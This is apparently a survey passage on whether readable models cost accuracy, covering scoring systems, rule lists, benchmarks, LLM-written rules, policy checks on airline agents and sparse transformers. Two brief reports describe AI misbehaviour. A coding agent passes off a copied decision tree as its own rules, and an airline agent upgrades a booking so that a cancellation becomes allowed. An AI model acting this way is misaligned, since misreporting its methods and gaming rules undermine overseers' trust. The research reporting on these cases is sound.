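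A scoring system gives whole-number points for a few facts and adds them up. Doctors have long made such scores by hand, but an algorithm can choose both the facts and the points. Rudin and Carlson describe one called 2HELPS2B, which estimates the risk that an intensive care patient will have a seizure. It has six items, mostly patterns in a recording of brain activity. Five are worth one point and one is worth two. The risk is below 5% for a patient with no points, 26.9% for one with two points, and 73.1% for one with four.

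An additive model replaces the points with curves:

score = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + g₃(x₃) + …

Each g is a curve for one input, and it can bend. The risk of default, for example, might hardly change until debt payments reach 35% of income and then climb steeply, which a linear formula with a single coefficient for debt would miss. A person can plot each curve and judge whether its shape makes sense. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model was largely of this kind.

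The opaque models tested should include random forests, neural networks and boosted trees. Boosting adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it, and XGBoost is a popular program for it. Rudin and Carlson advise trying several methods and, if they perform similarly after tuning, keeping the simplest or most meaningful one.

### Rudin's argument that the trade-off is often a myth

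The best-known challenge to the trade-off comes from Rudin, who calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim is narrower than many readers assume, since it mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, in practice tables with columns such as age, income or blood pressure. On well-prepared data of this kind, Rudin argues, neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than much simpler models.

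Part of the evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The project used messy free-text repair tickets, inspection reports and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. When the data were held fixed, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team improved performance much more by reading a model, noticing something odd, correcting the data and retraining. Its most accurate predictors were sparse models (models with few inputs) produced this way.

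Rudin concludes that readability can raise accuracy, a benefit that a single comparison on fixed data misses. This is a convincing reason to build a readable model first. But a team could then use that model to clean the data and train an opaque one on the result, so the argument is less convincing as a reason to use only the readable model.

Rudin's most striking example is COMPAS, the American courts' secret rearrest score. An algorithm called CORELS produced this rule list from data on people in Broward County, Florida:

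1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Florida data, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. The list needs only age, sex and the number of prior offences, compared with more than 130 factors for COMPAS.

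The extra factors also create more chances for mistakes, because people type them in by hand. If each field has a 1% chance of containing an error, and errors occur independently, the share of 130-field forms with at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

If each field on a form independently has a 1% chance of being entered wrongly, a form with three fields has a 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, chance of containing at least one error. Many errors will be too small to change the outcome, but Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS forms have sometimes decided whether a person got bail. A score may therefore be more accurate on carefully checked records than in a busy courthouse.

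However, COMPAS is a weaker benchmark than it seems. Experts designed it from surveys and their own knowledge, and Rudin believes it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The tie shows that COMPAS's secrecy and 130 factors did not make it more accurate than three rules in Broward County, but it does not show that three rules can match the best neural network. For that, Rudin relies on other studies of rearrest, in which interpretable methods did about as well as standard machine learning methods. The methods may perform similarly because much of what leads to an arrest is not recorded on any form, which limits every model.

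Matching COMPAS does not make the list fair. The list predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record. But anyone can see this rule and object to it, which is harder with a secret score.

Credit scoring is closer to the loan example. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black-box model that predicts default and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues submitted an additive model instead and won one of the prizes. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes on FICO's data, which the organisers had not expected.

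Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, share Rudin's distrust of post hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold", but not Rudin's optimism about the accuracy of interpretable models. They argue that in some cases, in medicine and elsewhere, choosing an interpretable model means accepting a less accurate one, and that it is better to acknowledge this openly. The two positions are compatible, because a trade-off can occur in some cases without being inevitable, but they differ over how often it occurs. Rudin wrote in 2018 of never having found a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box, but Rudin is unusually good at building interpretable models, so this experience may not be typical.

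Rudin also proposed that any organisation introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A hospital or bank can ask a supplier for that figure even if no law requires it. If the supplier doesn't have one, it has not shown that the black box performs better than an interpretable model.

### Why a good simple model is likely to exist

Accurate simple models turn up so often that the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, says one might find it "absolutely magical". Rudin's explanation is less mysterious, and rests on what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which quite different models fit the same data almost equally well. The Rashomon set is the collection of all models whose error is close to the best:

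R(ε) = {f in F : error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε}

Here F is the family of models under consideration and ε is the extra error someone will tolerate. If the bank's best model misclassifies 14% of loans and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F that misclassifies 15% or fewer.

Such a set can be very large, partly because different columns contain similar information. People with heavy debt payments have often also missed a payment or asked for a large loan, so a model can use one of these facts in place of another. Another reason is that some cases have close to even odds. If 50 out of 100 similar borrowers default, a model that refuses them all and a model that approves them all make the same number of mistakes. Each such choice leads to a different model with almost the same error.

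Rudin argues that a large and varied set of good models probably includes some that a simple function can approximate, and so probably includes a simple model. This may not hold for a particular dataset, but the bank can gauge its chances by comparing several methods. If a random forest, a boosted tree and a neural network all reach about 86%, the set is probably large, and the bank has good reason to spend some weeks looking for a short rule list. If one method beats the others by ten points, the search is less likely to succeed.

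The simple model can be hard to find even when it exists, because the number of possible rule lists grows very quickly with the number of columns. Older methods add one condition at a time and may end up with 200 conditions when five would have done as well. CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out large groups of lists without trying them. It found the best possible list for the Florida data, as measured by the formula above, in under a minute. A bank that tried only an old tree-growing program and got a poor result has therefore learned little about how well a readable model could do.

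Having many equally good models troubled Breiman, but Rudin sees it as an advantage because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them without losing accuracy. For the refused applicant, the advantage is mixed, because she might have been approved under another list with the same error rate. The bank can give her a faithful reason under the list it chose, but it should also be able to explain why it chose that list.

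### When a gap is only noise

Suppose the opaque model gets 860 of the 1,000 test loans right and the rule list gets 850. The bank might conclude that readability costs one percentage point of accuracy. But another 1,000 loans would have produced slightly different counts, and the standard error measures by how much. For a model with accuracy p on n cases, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives 1.10 percentage points for the opaque model and 1.13 for the list. If the bank had tested the two models on separate sets of 1,000 loans, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.10² + 1.13²), or about 1.6 points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so the true gap could be anywhere from 2.1 points in favour of the list to 4.1 points in favour of the opaque model.

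A paired test does better by running both models on the same loans and looking only at those where one was right and the other wrong. Loans that both models got right, or both got wrong, say nothing about which is better. Suppose the opaque model alone was right about b = 40 loans and the list alone was right about c = 30. The standard error of the gap is then

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √69.9 / 1,000 ≈ 0.84 percentage points

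and the range narrows to between 0.6 points in favour of the list and 2.6 in favour of the opaque model. It still includes zero. Seventy tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 30 about 28% of the time.

The same one-point gap would be much stronger evidence if the models disagreed about only 14 loans and the opaque model was right about 12 of them. The range would then run from 0.3 to 1.7 points, and a split that uneven happens by chance only about 1.3% of the time. The accuracy figures are 86% and 85% in both cases, so a supplier who reports only those figures hasn't given the bank enough information to judge the gap.

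Finding no difference also doesn't show that the models are equally good, because a range that reaches 2.6 points includes losses the bank might care about. The bank should therefore decide before the test how much accuracy it would give up for a readable model. If it settles on two points, a test with 1,000 loans and 70 disagreements cannot rule out a larger loss. With 4,000 loans and the same proportions, the range would be 0.2 to 1.8 points, and the bank could conclude that the opaque model is slightly better, but by less than the two points it is willing to give up.

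A difference in accuracy is easier to judge as a number of people affected. For a bank with 10,000 applications a year, a one-point drop in accuracy means 100 more wrong decisions. These may be refusals of people who would have repaid or loans to people who won't, and the accuracy figure counts both the same. The bank can weigh these extra errors against the mistakes that applicants would catch if they knew why they were refused. The test can't detect those mistakes because it treats the bank's records as correct.

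### What comparisons on tables have found

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) report the broadest direct comparison in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*. They tested seven kinds of additive model against seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. An extensive search for good settings brought the total to 68,500 runs. They found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a smaller comparison, of five additive models and six common ones on 12 datasets, with much the same result.

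These results make an additive model an obvious candidate for the bank, but they don't show which readable model will do best on its data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods with one another on 216 datasets. Additive models and learned formulas were consistently strong at predicting numbers, such as prices. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower will default, there was no stable ranking, and the measurable properties of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would do best, so the bank has to try several. The methods that enforce simplicity also took much longer to train, but the extra time is usually small compared with a year of lending.

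In *It's Just Not That Simple*, a study of public policy, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) show how much the comparison between transparent and opaque models can depend on the measure of performance. They used records of 1,044 Portuguese students to predict who would fail, and of about 21,600 houses in King County, Washington, to predict which were worth at least $645,000. They assumed that the school could tutor only a quarter of its students and that tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses. So besides accuracy, they measured precision in the top quarter, meaning the share of a model's highest-ranked cases that really were failing students or expensive houses.

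| Task and measure | Best readable model | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Students, accuracy | 88% | 89% |
| Students, precision in the top quarter | 77% | 77% |
| Houses, accuracy | 88% | 89% |
| Houses, precision in the top quarter | 78% | 85% |

The differences in accuracy were less than one percentage point before rounding. For the students, that is about ten people, which could easily be due to chance. But of every 1,000 houses the assessors visited, 850 would have been expensive if they had used the best opaque model, and 780 if they had used the best readable one. This gap didn't show up in accuracy because accuracy covers all the houses, including the cheap ones that no assessor would visit. Labeling every house as cheap would already have given an accuracy of 75%.

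The only readable models Bell and colleagues tested were a decision tree and three linear models; they did not include an additive model or a scoring system. The seven-point gap therefore applies only to those four models, and a stronger readable model might have narrowed it. The bank should still take the warning about measures seriously. If it plans to refuse the riskiest tenth of applicants, it should compare the models on that tenth.

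People may still struggle to understand a model that is readable in principle. In the same study, Bell and colleagues asked 168 people who work in education and 168 who work in property to predict a model's output and name its most important input. On average, they did no better with the readable models than with the opaque ones, and found the readable ones more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed that the question at the top mattered most. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that naming the most important input was itself a confusing task, and participants spent about ten minutes on an online survey, unlike an auditor studying a loan model. Even so, a bank that gives up accuracy for readability should check that its staff can understand the model.

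Opaque models for tables have also improved since Rudin wrote. The newest are foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance on many tables so that they can make predictions for a new one straight away. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares one of them, TabPFN, with XGBoost on the same 49 datasets. TabPFN scored 0.854 on average and XGBoost 0.828. The 95% range for the difference was 0.010 to 0.047, which excludes zero, so the advantage is probably real. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) cites a separate benchmark in which a later version of TabPFN substantially outperformed tuned tree models.

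The advantage does not hold for every medical table. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports scores of 0.842 for the newer TabPFN-3 and 0.828 for XGBoost on a diabetes dataset, but the results varied between runs by more than that difference. On two large collections of intensive care records, XGBoost scored about three points higher.

These figures mean that a readable model that matched the best opaque one in 2018 may not match the best one now. They do not measure how much performance is lost by using a readable model, because TabPFN and XGBoost are both opaque. The industry analyst AIMultiple did include a readable model, logistic regression, in its benchmark. On small tables of numbers, logistic regression had an average AUC of 91.2%, against 93.7% for the best foundation model. On small tables that mixed numbers with categories, such as type of employment,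 logistic regression's average fell to 77.5%. Most loan files are mixed, so a bank that tries no other readable model could badly overestimate how much performance it would lose by choosing a readable one.

### From tables to text

Comparisons on text are rarer and harder to interpret. Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2025), in *AI for Regulatory Affairs*, took 42,000 descriptions of medical devices from a Chinese government register and trained models to sort them into low, medium and high risk. Logistic regression got 82% right, XGBoost 86% and a neural network 88.3%. Two language models, given a description and asked for its risk level, got about 46%.

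The language models did much worse, but the comparison was uneven. They were small, with seven and eight billion parameters, and had no training on the task, while the other models had learned from tens of thousands of labelled examples. The language models were also tested on a separate sample of 1,000 devices, and Han and colleagues warn against comparing the results directly. The lack of training could explain much more of the gap than the sample size, which gives a standard error of only about 1.6 points. Much larger language models are also now available. Still, the study shows that an organisation with thousands of labelled texts should not assume that a language model will sort them better than a small classifier.

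The logistic regression was also less readable than its name suggests. A transparent model needs inputs that people can understand, as well as an understandable formula. Here, an earlier language model, BERT, first turned each description into 768 numbers, and the regression learned coefficients for those numbers. None of the numbers stands for a word such as "implantable" or "needle", so a regulator could read every coefficient and still not know why a device was classed as high-risk.

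The neural network's overall accuracy of 88.3% also conflicts with the study's own breakdown by class, in which the network correctly identified 39% of the low-risk devices, 75% of the medium-risk ones and 83% of the high-risk ones. Overall accuracy is an average of the accuracy within each class, weighted by class size, so it can't be higher than the accuracy in the best class. If the breakdown is right, the network's overall accuracy was at most about 83%, roughly level with logistic regression. The two models also identified the same share of high-risk devices, the class a regulator would least want to miss.

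A more readable model would use inputs that a person can check, such as whether the description mentions an implant or contact with blood. Han and colleagues suggest adding hand-made features of this kind alongside the opaque ones. An expert can write them, or a language model can draft them for an expert to review. The bank or hospital could then use the same paired test to compare a scoring system built on those features with the best opaque classifier.

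Readable features are harder to find in raw data such as the pixels of a scan or the sound wave of a voice, because one pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin and Carlson accept that a neural network may be the right choice for such data. But Rudin describes an image network that is partly interpretable by design. To identify a bird, it compares parts of the photograph with parts of its training photographs, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities. Rudin's colleagues built it from ordinary networks, and it was about as accurate as those networks. However, it still learned its own measure of similarity, so a reader can see which parts it matched but not fully why.

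The evidence for readable models is therefore strongest for the loan, where the inputs are mostly columns of numbers and the output is yes or no. It applies only partly to the diagnosis. A scoring system can use age, temperature and blood results, but a patient's history is often in pages of notes, and the doctor wants a list of possible conditions drawn from hundreds.

A helpline for people in distress could make this comparison for only parts of its work. It could use past messages that counsellors have labelled to test whether a word-based score identifies those needing a human counsellor immediately as well as a language model does. It could not do the same for replies. A rule list can pick from answers that counsellors wrote in advance, but it cannot hold a conversation or respond to the details of what someone has just said.

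## Keeping the language model out of the final decision

An organisation can use a language model to handle text and still leave the final decision to something people can read. The model can write rules in advance but have no role in applying them. It can chat with users while expert-approved answers cover the risky questions. Or it can propose actions that a separate program checks against written rules. Researchers call such combinations neuro-symbolic because they join a neural network to symbolic rules. People can inspect the rules but not the language model, so the system's transparency depends on how much of the decision the rules determine.

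### Letting the model write the rules

In October, *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) introduced CLIPPER, which uses a language model to write a short set of rules from past cases. CLIPPER adapts SLIPPER, a 1999 program that finds rules by statistical search, keeping most of the procedure but asking a language model for each rule.

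Suppose a bank wants rules that identify loans likely to default. CLIPPER starts by predicting the commoner outcome, repayment, for everyone, and gives more weight to the loans this prediction gets wrong. It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a sample of up to 100 past loans, favouring those with the most weight.
2. Show the sample to the language model, with the outcomes, and ask for one rule that covers many defaulters and few other borrowers.
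3. Score the rule on all the training loans, including those the model did not see.
4. Keep the rule if it separates defaulters from other borrowers better than the default prediction does. Otherwise discard it and adjust the default.
5. Change the weights so that the next sample contains more of the loans that the rules so far fail to explain.

Each rule that CLIPPER keeps gets a vote. If p is the total weight of the defaulters it covers, q the total weight of the other borrowers it covers, and n the number of training cases, the vote is

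α = ½ ln((p + ε) / (q + ε)), with ε = 1/(2n)

For each borrower the rule covers, CLIPPER multiplies the weight by e^(−α) if the borrower defaulted and by e^α otherwise. It then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, the task is to predict which people earn more than $50,000 a year, using 250 training cases. The first rule covers married people aged 30 or over who have at least a bachelor's degree and work at least 40 hours a week. For this rule, p is 0.141 and q is 0.016, so the vote is about 1.04. Before rescaling, the high earners the rule covers keep about 35% of their weight, while the people it wrongly covers have their weight multiplied by 2.8.

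The finished program judges a new case by adding the votes of the matching rules to a default score and checking whether the total is above zero. It does not call a language model. The bank can explain a refusal by listing the matching rules and their votes, and this explanation is faithful because those votes produced the result. If the bank does not want to consider marital status, it can find that condition in the rules, delete it and measure the effect on accuracy.

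### What the written rules gain and hide

Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on public tables that included credit, health and rearrest data. With 1,200 training cases, when both programs could use only samples of 100 to write a rule, CLIPPER's average error was 22.5% and SLIPPER's was 23.4%. But SLIPPER can also search all 1,200 cases, which lowered its error to 22.0%. CLIPPER did better than that, at 21.7%, only when its prompt included statistics that SLIPPER's search had computed from the full data.

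The language model therefore adds little on tabular data. On the credit data, CLIPPER with the extra statistics had an error of 29.6%, compared with 30.5% for SLIPPER and 28.4% for RuleFit, an older method that combines rules with a linear formula. A bank could include CLIPPER among its readable candidates, but should not expect it to be the most accurate. Kumar and colleagues compared it only with other readable methods, so the bank would still need its own paired test to measure how much accuracy it loses by not using an opaque model.

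The rule sets were usually short, with medians of about 5 to 14 rules depending on the version of CLIPPER and the amount of data. Individual rule sets varied much more in length. When trained on 2,000 cases, one version produced anywhere from 1 to 74 rules, and a loan officer would struggle to keep track of 74.

CLIPPER's advantage was larger on text. On five tasks involving spam and customer reviews, with 750 training examples, its average error was 14.8%, against 26.0% for SLIPPER and 21.3% for the best of the other readable methods. Some of this advantage could come from memory, because the language model may have seen these public datasets in training. On a dataset whose labels appeared after the model's training ended, the gap was smaller, at 6.9% against 8.4%. There, CLIPPER's advantage depended on its use of patterns that match exact strings of text. When its rules could test only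 whether a word was present, as SLIPPER's do, its error rose to 9.0%.

Nobody can see why the language model proposed a particular rule. Its background knowledge has some influence, since the average error with 250 training cases rose from 22.7% to 23.8% when Kumar and colleagues replaced variable names such as "marital status" with meaningless codes. The bank can check whether a rule fits its past loans, but not which associations led the model to propose it. If past decisions were biased, a biased rule may fit them well.

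A readable rule can also come from a different method than its user expects. In a separate experiment, Kumar and colleagues asked general coding agents to examine the cases and then write short if-then rules. In 10 of 24 runs, an agent called Sol installed standard machine-learning software. In one run on the credit data, it used this software to fit a decision tree, then copied the tree's questions into its answer as if it had written the rules itself. When the researchers forbade this, Sol's average error rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. The copied rules still accurately described how the program classified people, but they did not show where they came from.

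The language model can also write training examples instead of rules. In *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (Gao, Yadav and colleagues, 2026), a language model divided each label into likely reasons, such as "positive due to plot", and wrote sample texts for each reason. A Tsetlin machine, which learns rules about combinations of words, used these texts to find words that signal each reason. A second Tsetlin machine then learned from real texts with those signals added. It performed about as well as BERT and needed no language model after training. Its rules use actual words, such as "parliament" and "election" for politics, so they are easier to check than coefficients on BERT's 768 numbers. But the first machine had 150 rules for each reason, and a vote among hundreds of rules is much harder to follow than a single rule.

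### Approved answers for risky questions

A system that holds conversations needs a language model, but the model doesn't have to answer every question. *SafeGenChat* (Aydin, Lakkaraju and colleagues) describes a chatbot about HIV that sends risky questions to a rule-based program and the rest to a small Llama model. The program draws on 47 questions and answers published by UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV/AIDS, and can also decline to answer.

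The language model first drafts a reply, with the two most similar approved questions and their answers in its prompt. A controller then decides whether to use the draft:

1. It looks for risky words. For example, "medication" signals high risk and "die" unacceptable risk. If the risk exceeds a fixed limit, the rule-based program answers.
2. Until the rule-based program has handled 15 questions, it answers all of them, which provides a record for judging the model's drafts.
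3. After that, the controller combines the risk with the model's confidence and its past agreement with approved answers. If the result is too low, the rule-based program answers.
4. If an approved answer is available for comparison, the draft must be similar enough to it. If none is available, the controller accepts the draft.

A reviewer can read the word list, the limits and the approved answers, and the screen shows which part of the system wrote each reply, but the model's replies remain opaque. The controller measures confidence by the probability the model assigned to its own words, which Aydin and colleagues acknowledge is a poor guide to whether an answer is right.

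The last step is weakest on questions the experts never anticipated, where a check is most needed. There may be no approved answer to compare with the draft, in which case the controller treats the draft as correct. The word list can fail too. If it contains "medication" but not "pills", the message "I stopped taking my pills" is handled as an ordinary question. The user would see a fluent reply and no sign of the failure.

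Approved answers can also fail in conversation. One UNAIDS answer tells readers to follow "the advice given in question 11". This makes sense on a web page that lists all the questions, but not to someone who has asked only one.

Aydin and colleagues tested a separate program for detecting harmful text on the 47 approved questions and answers. The chatbot's controller doesn't use this detector, since it relies on the word list. The detector rated 43 of the 47 (91.5%) harmless, whether it was given the question alone or with its answer, and they counted these ratings as correct. But they assumed that all 47 were safe, so the test could reveal only false alarms, and a detector that called everything harmless would have scored 100%. They did not measure whether the chatbot answered correctly or sent questions to the right place, and they ran no trial with users.

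In *Lighthouse*, Aydin, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested a later system built on the same design against other chatbots for an archive of civil rights documents in South Carolina. On 50 factual questions, the rule-based version matched the reference answers best and the combined version came second, ahead of the language models alone. However, the team had trained the rule-based version on questions from the same set, so the result mainly shows that looking up an answer works when someone has already written it. The scoring also penalised correct answers that were longer than the reference.

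The main loss in performance is therefore coverage. A rule-based chatbot cannot answer a question nobody anticipated, and adding answers takes work. For questions of historical judgement, the Lighthouse team had three graduate students answer separately, a scholar combine the answers, and another expert evaluate the result.

### Checking what the model is about to do

Some language models can take actions, such as cancelling a booking through an airline's software. Winikoff, in *LLM-Symbolic Systems*, tested how well they follow written rules when choosing actions. In a simple exercise, ChatGPT and Claude had to choose a rescue drone's next action from a ranked list of priorities. ChatGPT was right in all six cases and Claude in five. Claude's mistake was to keep the drone with an injured person when the instructions ranked checking on a newly detected person higher. Both models made mistakes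 when Winikoff put the priorities in a less sensible order.

A harder test used τ²-bench, in which a model follows a written policy while serving airline customers played by another language model. Winikoff examined 50 runs of a Qwen3 model, seven of which the benchmark counted as failures. In three, the model misapplied the policy. It treated a booking as less than 24 hours old because it compared only the dates, changed a ticket that could not be changed under the policy, and refused a cancellation that the policy allowed. In two others it handed the customer to a human without good reason, and in one it apparently cancelled three flights instead of two. The benchmark may have wrongly counted the seventh as a failure.

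Winikoff proposes checking each action against the policy before the booking system carries it out. Three cases are weak evidence for this, and Winikoff did not build the check. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested the idea on the same benchmark with four small programs. Each program takes the proposed action and the customer's records, then allows the action or rejects it with a reason.

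The checks raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat found almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test, and the 95% range for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 points. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested a rule check on the same benchmark and found that it reduced the share of runs with a wrongful change by 19 percentage points. These models are no longer the best available, so the success rates matter less than the kinds of error that checks can catch.

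When a check blocks an action, it records which rule the action broke. Without a check, 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures left the wrong result in the airline's records with no error message. But a check can't make the model take a permitted action that it wrongly refuses, and it can't detect when the model has misunderstood the customer. If the customer wanted two cancellations and the model attempts three, a check will let all three through if the policy allows them.

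A model can also satisfy a rule in an unintended way. *Soteria* (2026) describes a run in which an agent upgraded a booking to business class to make it eligible for cancellation. The benchmark gave full credit because the booking ended up cancelled as expected. A check of only the current ticket class would also have allowed the cancellation.

The checks are hard to write correctly. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn written policies into checks and found that 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones could not work as written. One rule required customers to authenticate before any action, but also blocked the lookups needed to authenticate them. After an automatic procedure repaired or removed the faulty rules, the share of airline changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. People must also review the rules that work, because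 these can still block the wrong actions. One of Reddy and colleagues' four programs was right all 161 times it blocked an action, while another was right only 5% of the time.

Many rules also depend on what was said in the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed a change. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, estimate that about two thirds of the airline's requirements do. They measured the share of tasks a model completed correctly in all four attempts. Adding code checks that had no access to the conversation raised this share from 46% to 52% for GPT-5.4, but lowered it from 72% to 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 because the checks blocked legitimate actions. A second language model that read the conversation did better, raising Claude's share to 78%. But that checking model is itself opaque, so nobody can read why it approved an action.

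### Which decisions the designs suit

Winikoff suggests that designers first ask whether a language model suits the task. If it does, they should decide whether the model will run in the finished system or only write code for it. They should also decide where symbolic reasoning could make up for the model's weaknesses, and whether the model or the symbolic component should control the system. An airline chatbot needs the model in control because customers speak to it directly. A lender can let the rules control the system and use the model only to read documents.

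For the loan, the model could extract the applicant's income and debts from her letters and pass them to the five-line rule. But it might record a quarterly payment of $900 as a monthly one, and the bank would then apply its rule correctly to the wrong figure. The bank should therefore show her each figure beside the sentence it came from and let her correct it before the decision. CLIPPER could help write the rule itself, but Kumar and colleagues warn that neither accuracy on a benchmark nor readable code makes a rule suitable for decisions about individuals.

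A hospital could divide the work in a similar way when the medical question is narrow. Kumar and colleagues also used CLIPPER to write readable code that finds values such as age and sodium level in patient notes. About 96% of the values the code returned were correct, and it got every requested value right in 87% of test cases. When the code finds nothing, it leaves a gap that a doctor can fill. A wrong value is harder to notice, so the doctor needs to see the passage it came from. The values could then go into a scoring system that uses age and blood results.

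None of these designs can produce a reliable list of possible diagnoses from open-ended notes. CLIPPER chose the right medical calculator for a patient's note, out of 55 options, at most 28.5% of the time. Diagnosis is a different task, but it also requires selecting from many options based on free text. A hospital could let an opaque model suggest diagnoses and use rules to flag any that conflict with the record. But those rules would not flag a blood clot missing from the suggestions unless someone had written a rule for when to consider one.

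For the person in distress, rules can help with tasks around the conversation, such as ensuring that the emergency number always appears. CLIPPER might also learn readable rules from past messages for deciding which new ones need a counsellor immediately. But someone who writes "I've given my cat to a neighbour and paid all the bills" may be in danger without using any word on a risk list. An approved answer may be too general to help, and no program can check whether a freely written reply follows a policy that says to be supportive. The helpline can have the model draft replies for a counsellor to approve. If the model replies directly, the helpline is relying on how the model behaved in testing, even with these rules in place.

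## Using a language model built to be readable, and what it costs

Surrounding a language model with rules leaves the model itself opaque, so some researchers have tried to train language models that are at least partly interpretable by design. This also lets them measure the trade-off, because a team can train one model with a readability constraint and another without it, then compare them. Two of these attempts have quantified the trade-off. A team at OpenAI forced small models to work with very few connections, so that people could trace the connections. The company Guide Labs built a larger model whose output passes through a layer of named concepts.

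### Training a model with very few connections

Nearly all language models are transformers, which are built from attention and MLP layers. Almost every weight in an ordinary transformer differs from zero, so each neuron takes input from almost everything available to it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers with mostly zero weights on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the weights furthest from zero in each layer and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first and lowered the number gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

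The small loan network shows why this might help. One of its units combined four facts about the applicant, with the largest weight, 1.9, on debt payments. If training had allowed the unit only that one weight, the result would be

h = max(0, 1.9x₂ + 0.1)

where x₂ is the share of income that goes on debt payments. The result depends on nothing else, so someone could reasonably label the unit "debt". The hope is that a language model with few connections will also give each concept its own neuron, because it cannot afford to spread the concept over many (the arrangement called superposition).

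To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each one, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task. They switched other parts off by fixing them at their average activation, and usually aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

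The remaining parts form a circuit of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one entry of the running vector. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. A neuron that reads one entry and writes to one entry therefore counts as three nodes and two edges. The team measured readability by the average number of edges per task, treating fewer edges as more readable.

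They then compared a sparse model with an ordinary one that predicted code equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given level of performance on the tasks.

### What the small circuits explain

The clearest example closes a string, which is a piece of text inside a program. Python programmers can open a string with a single or a double quotation mark and must close it with the same kind. The sparse model does this with 12 nodes and 9 edges:

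1. An early layer reads the opening mark. One neuron becomes positive for either kind of mark. Another becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it.
3. A positive copy raises the score of the double mark, and a negative copy raises the score of the single mark.

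A person can follow this whole computation. Gao and colleagues also tested whether the model uses its circuits. The model could still do the task when they fixed everything outside a circuit at its average value, but it did much worse when they removed only the circuit.

The explanation of a second circuit passed a harder test by predicting mistakes nobody had yet seen. In Python, a list inside another list ends with two closing brackets and a simple list ends with one. The model estimates the nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The model should therefore close a long nested list with too few brackets, and it did. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment had the opposite effect, making it add too many. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models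 of similar ability, so the circuit revealed something about models not built to be readable.

This is much better evidence of understanding than a label on a neuron, but it covers very simple behaviour. The team chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day examining each by hand. Even then, the main parts of the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team thought the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance. Some nodes in the quotation circuit also had other uses in ordinary code.

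The circuits also fall short of the strictest standard of faithfulness, which they meet on only some tasks. Under that standard, replacing one activation with another that supposedly means the same thing should leave the output unchanged. Gao and colleagues concede that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. Deciding from an applicant's letters whether to refuse a loan is much more complex than matching quotation marks, and nobody has found a circuit for anything like it.

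### The capability–interpretability frontier

Gao and colleagues plotted each model's error in predicting code against the size of its circuits. The best models form a frontier, along which smaller circuits come only with higher error. Keeping fewer nonzero weights in a model of fixed size moves it along the frontier, making its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. The larger model has more places to put the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them.

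This is the trade-off that DARPA's chart sketched, but with measured points and units on both axes. The measurements show that the trade-off is real for a model of a given size, and that a larger model can recover some of the performance lost to sparsity. However, the team found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. By comparison, Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs model, has 8 billion parameters.

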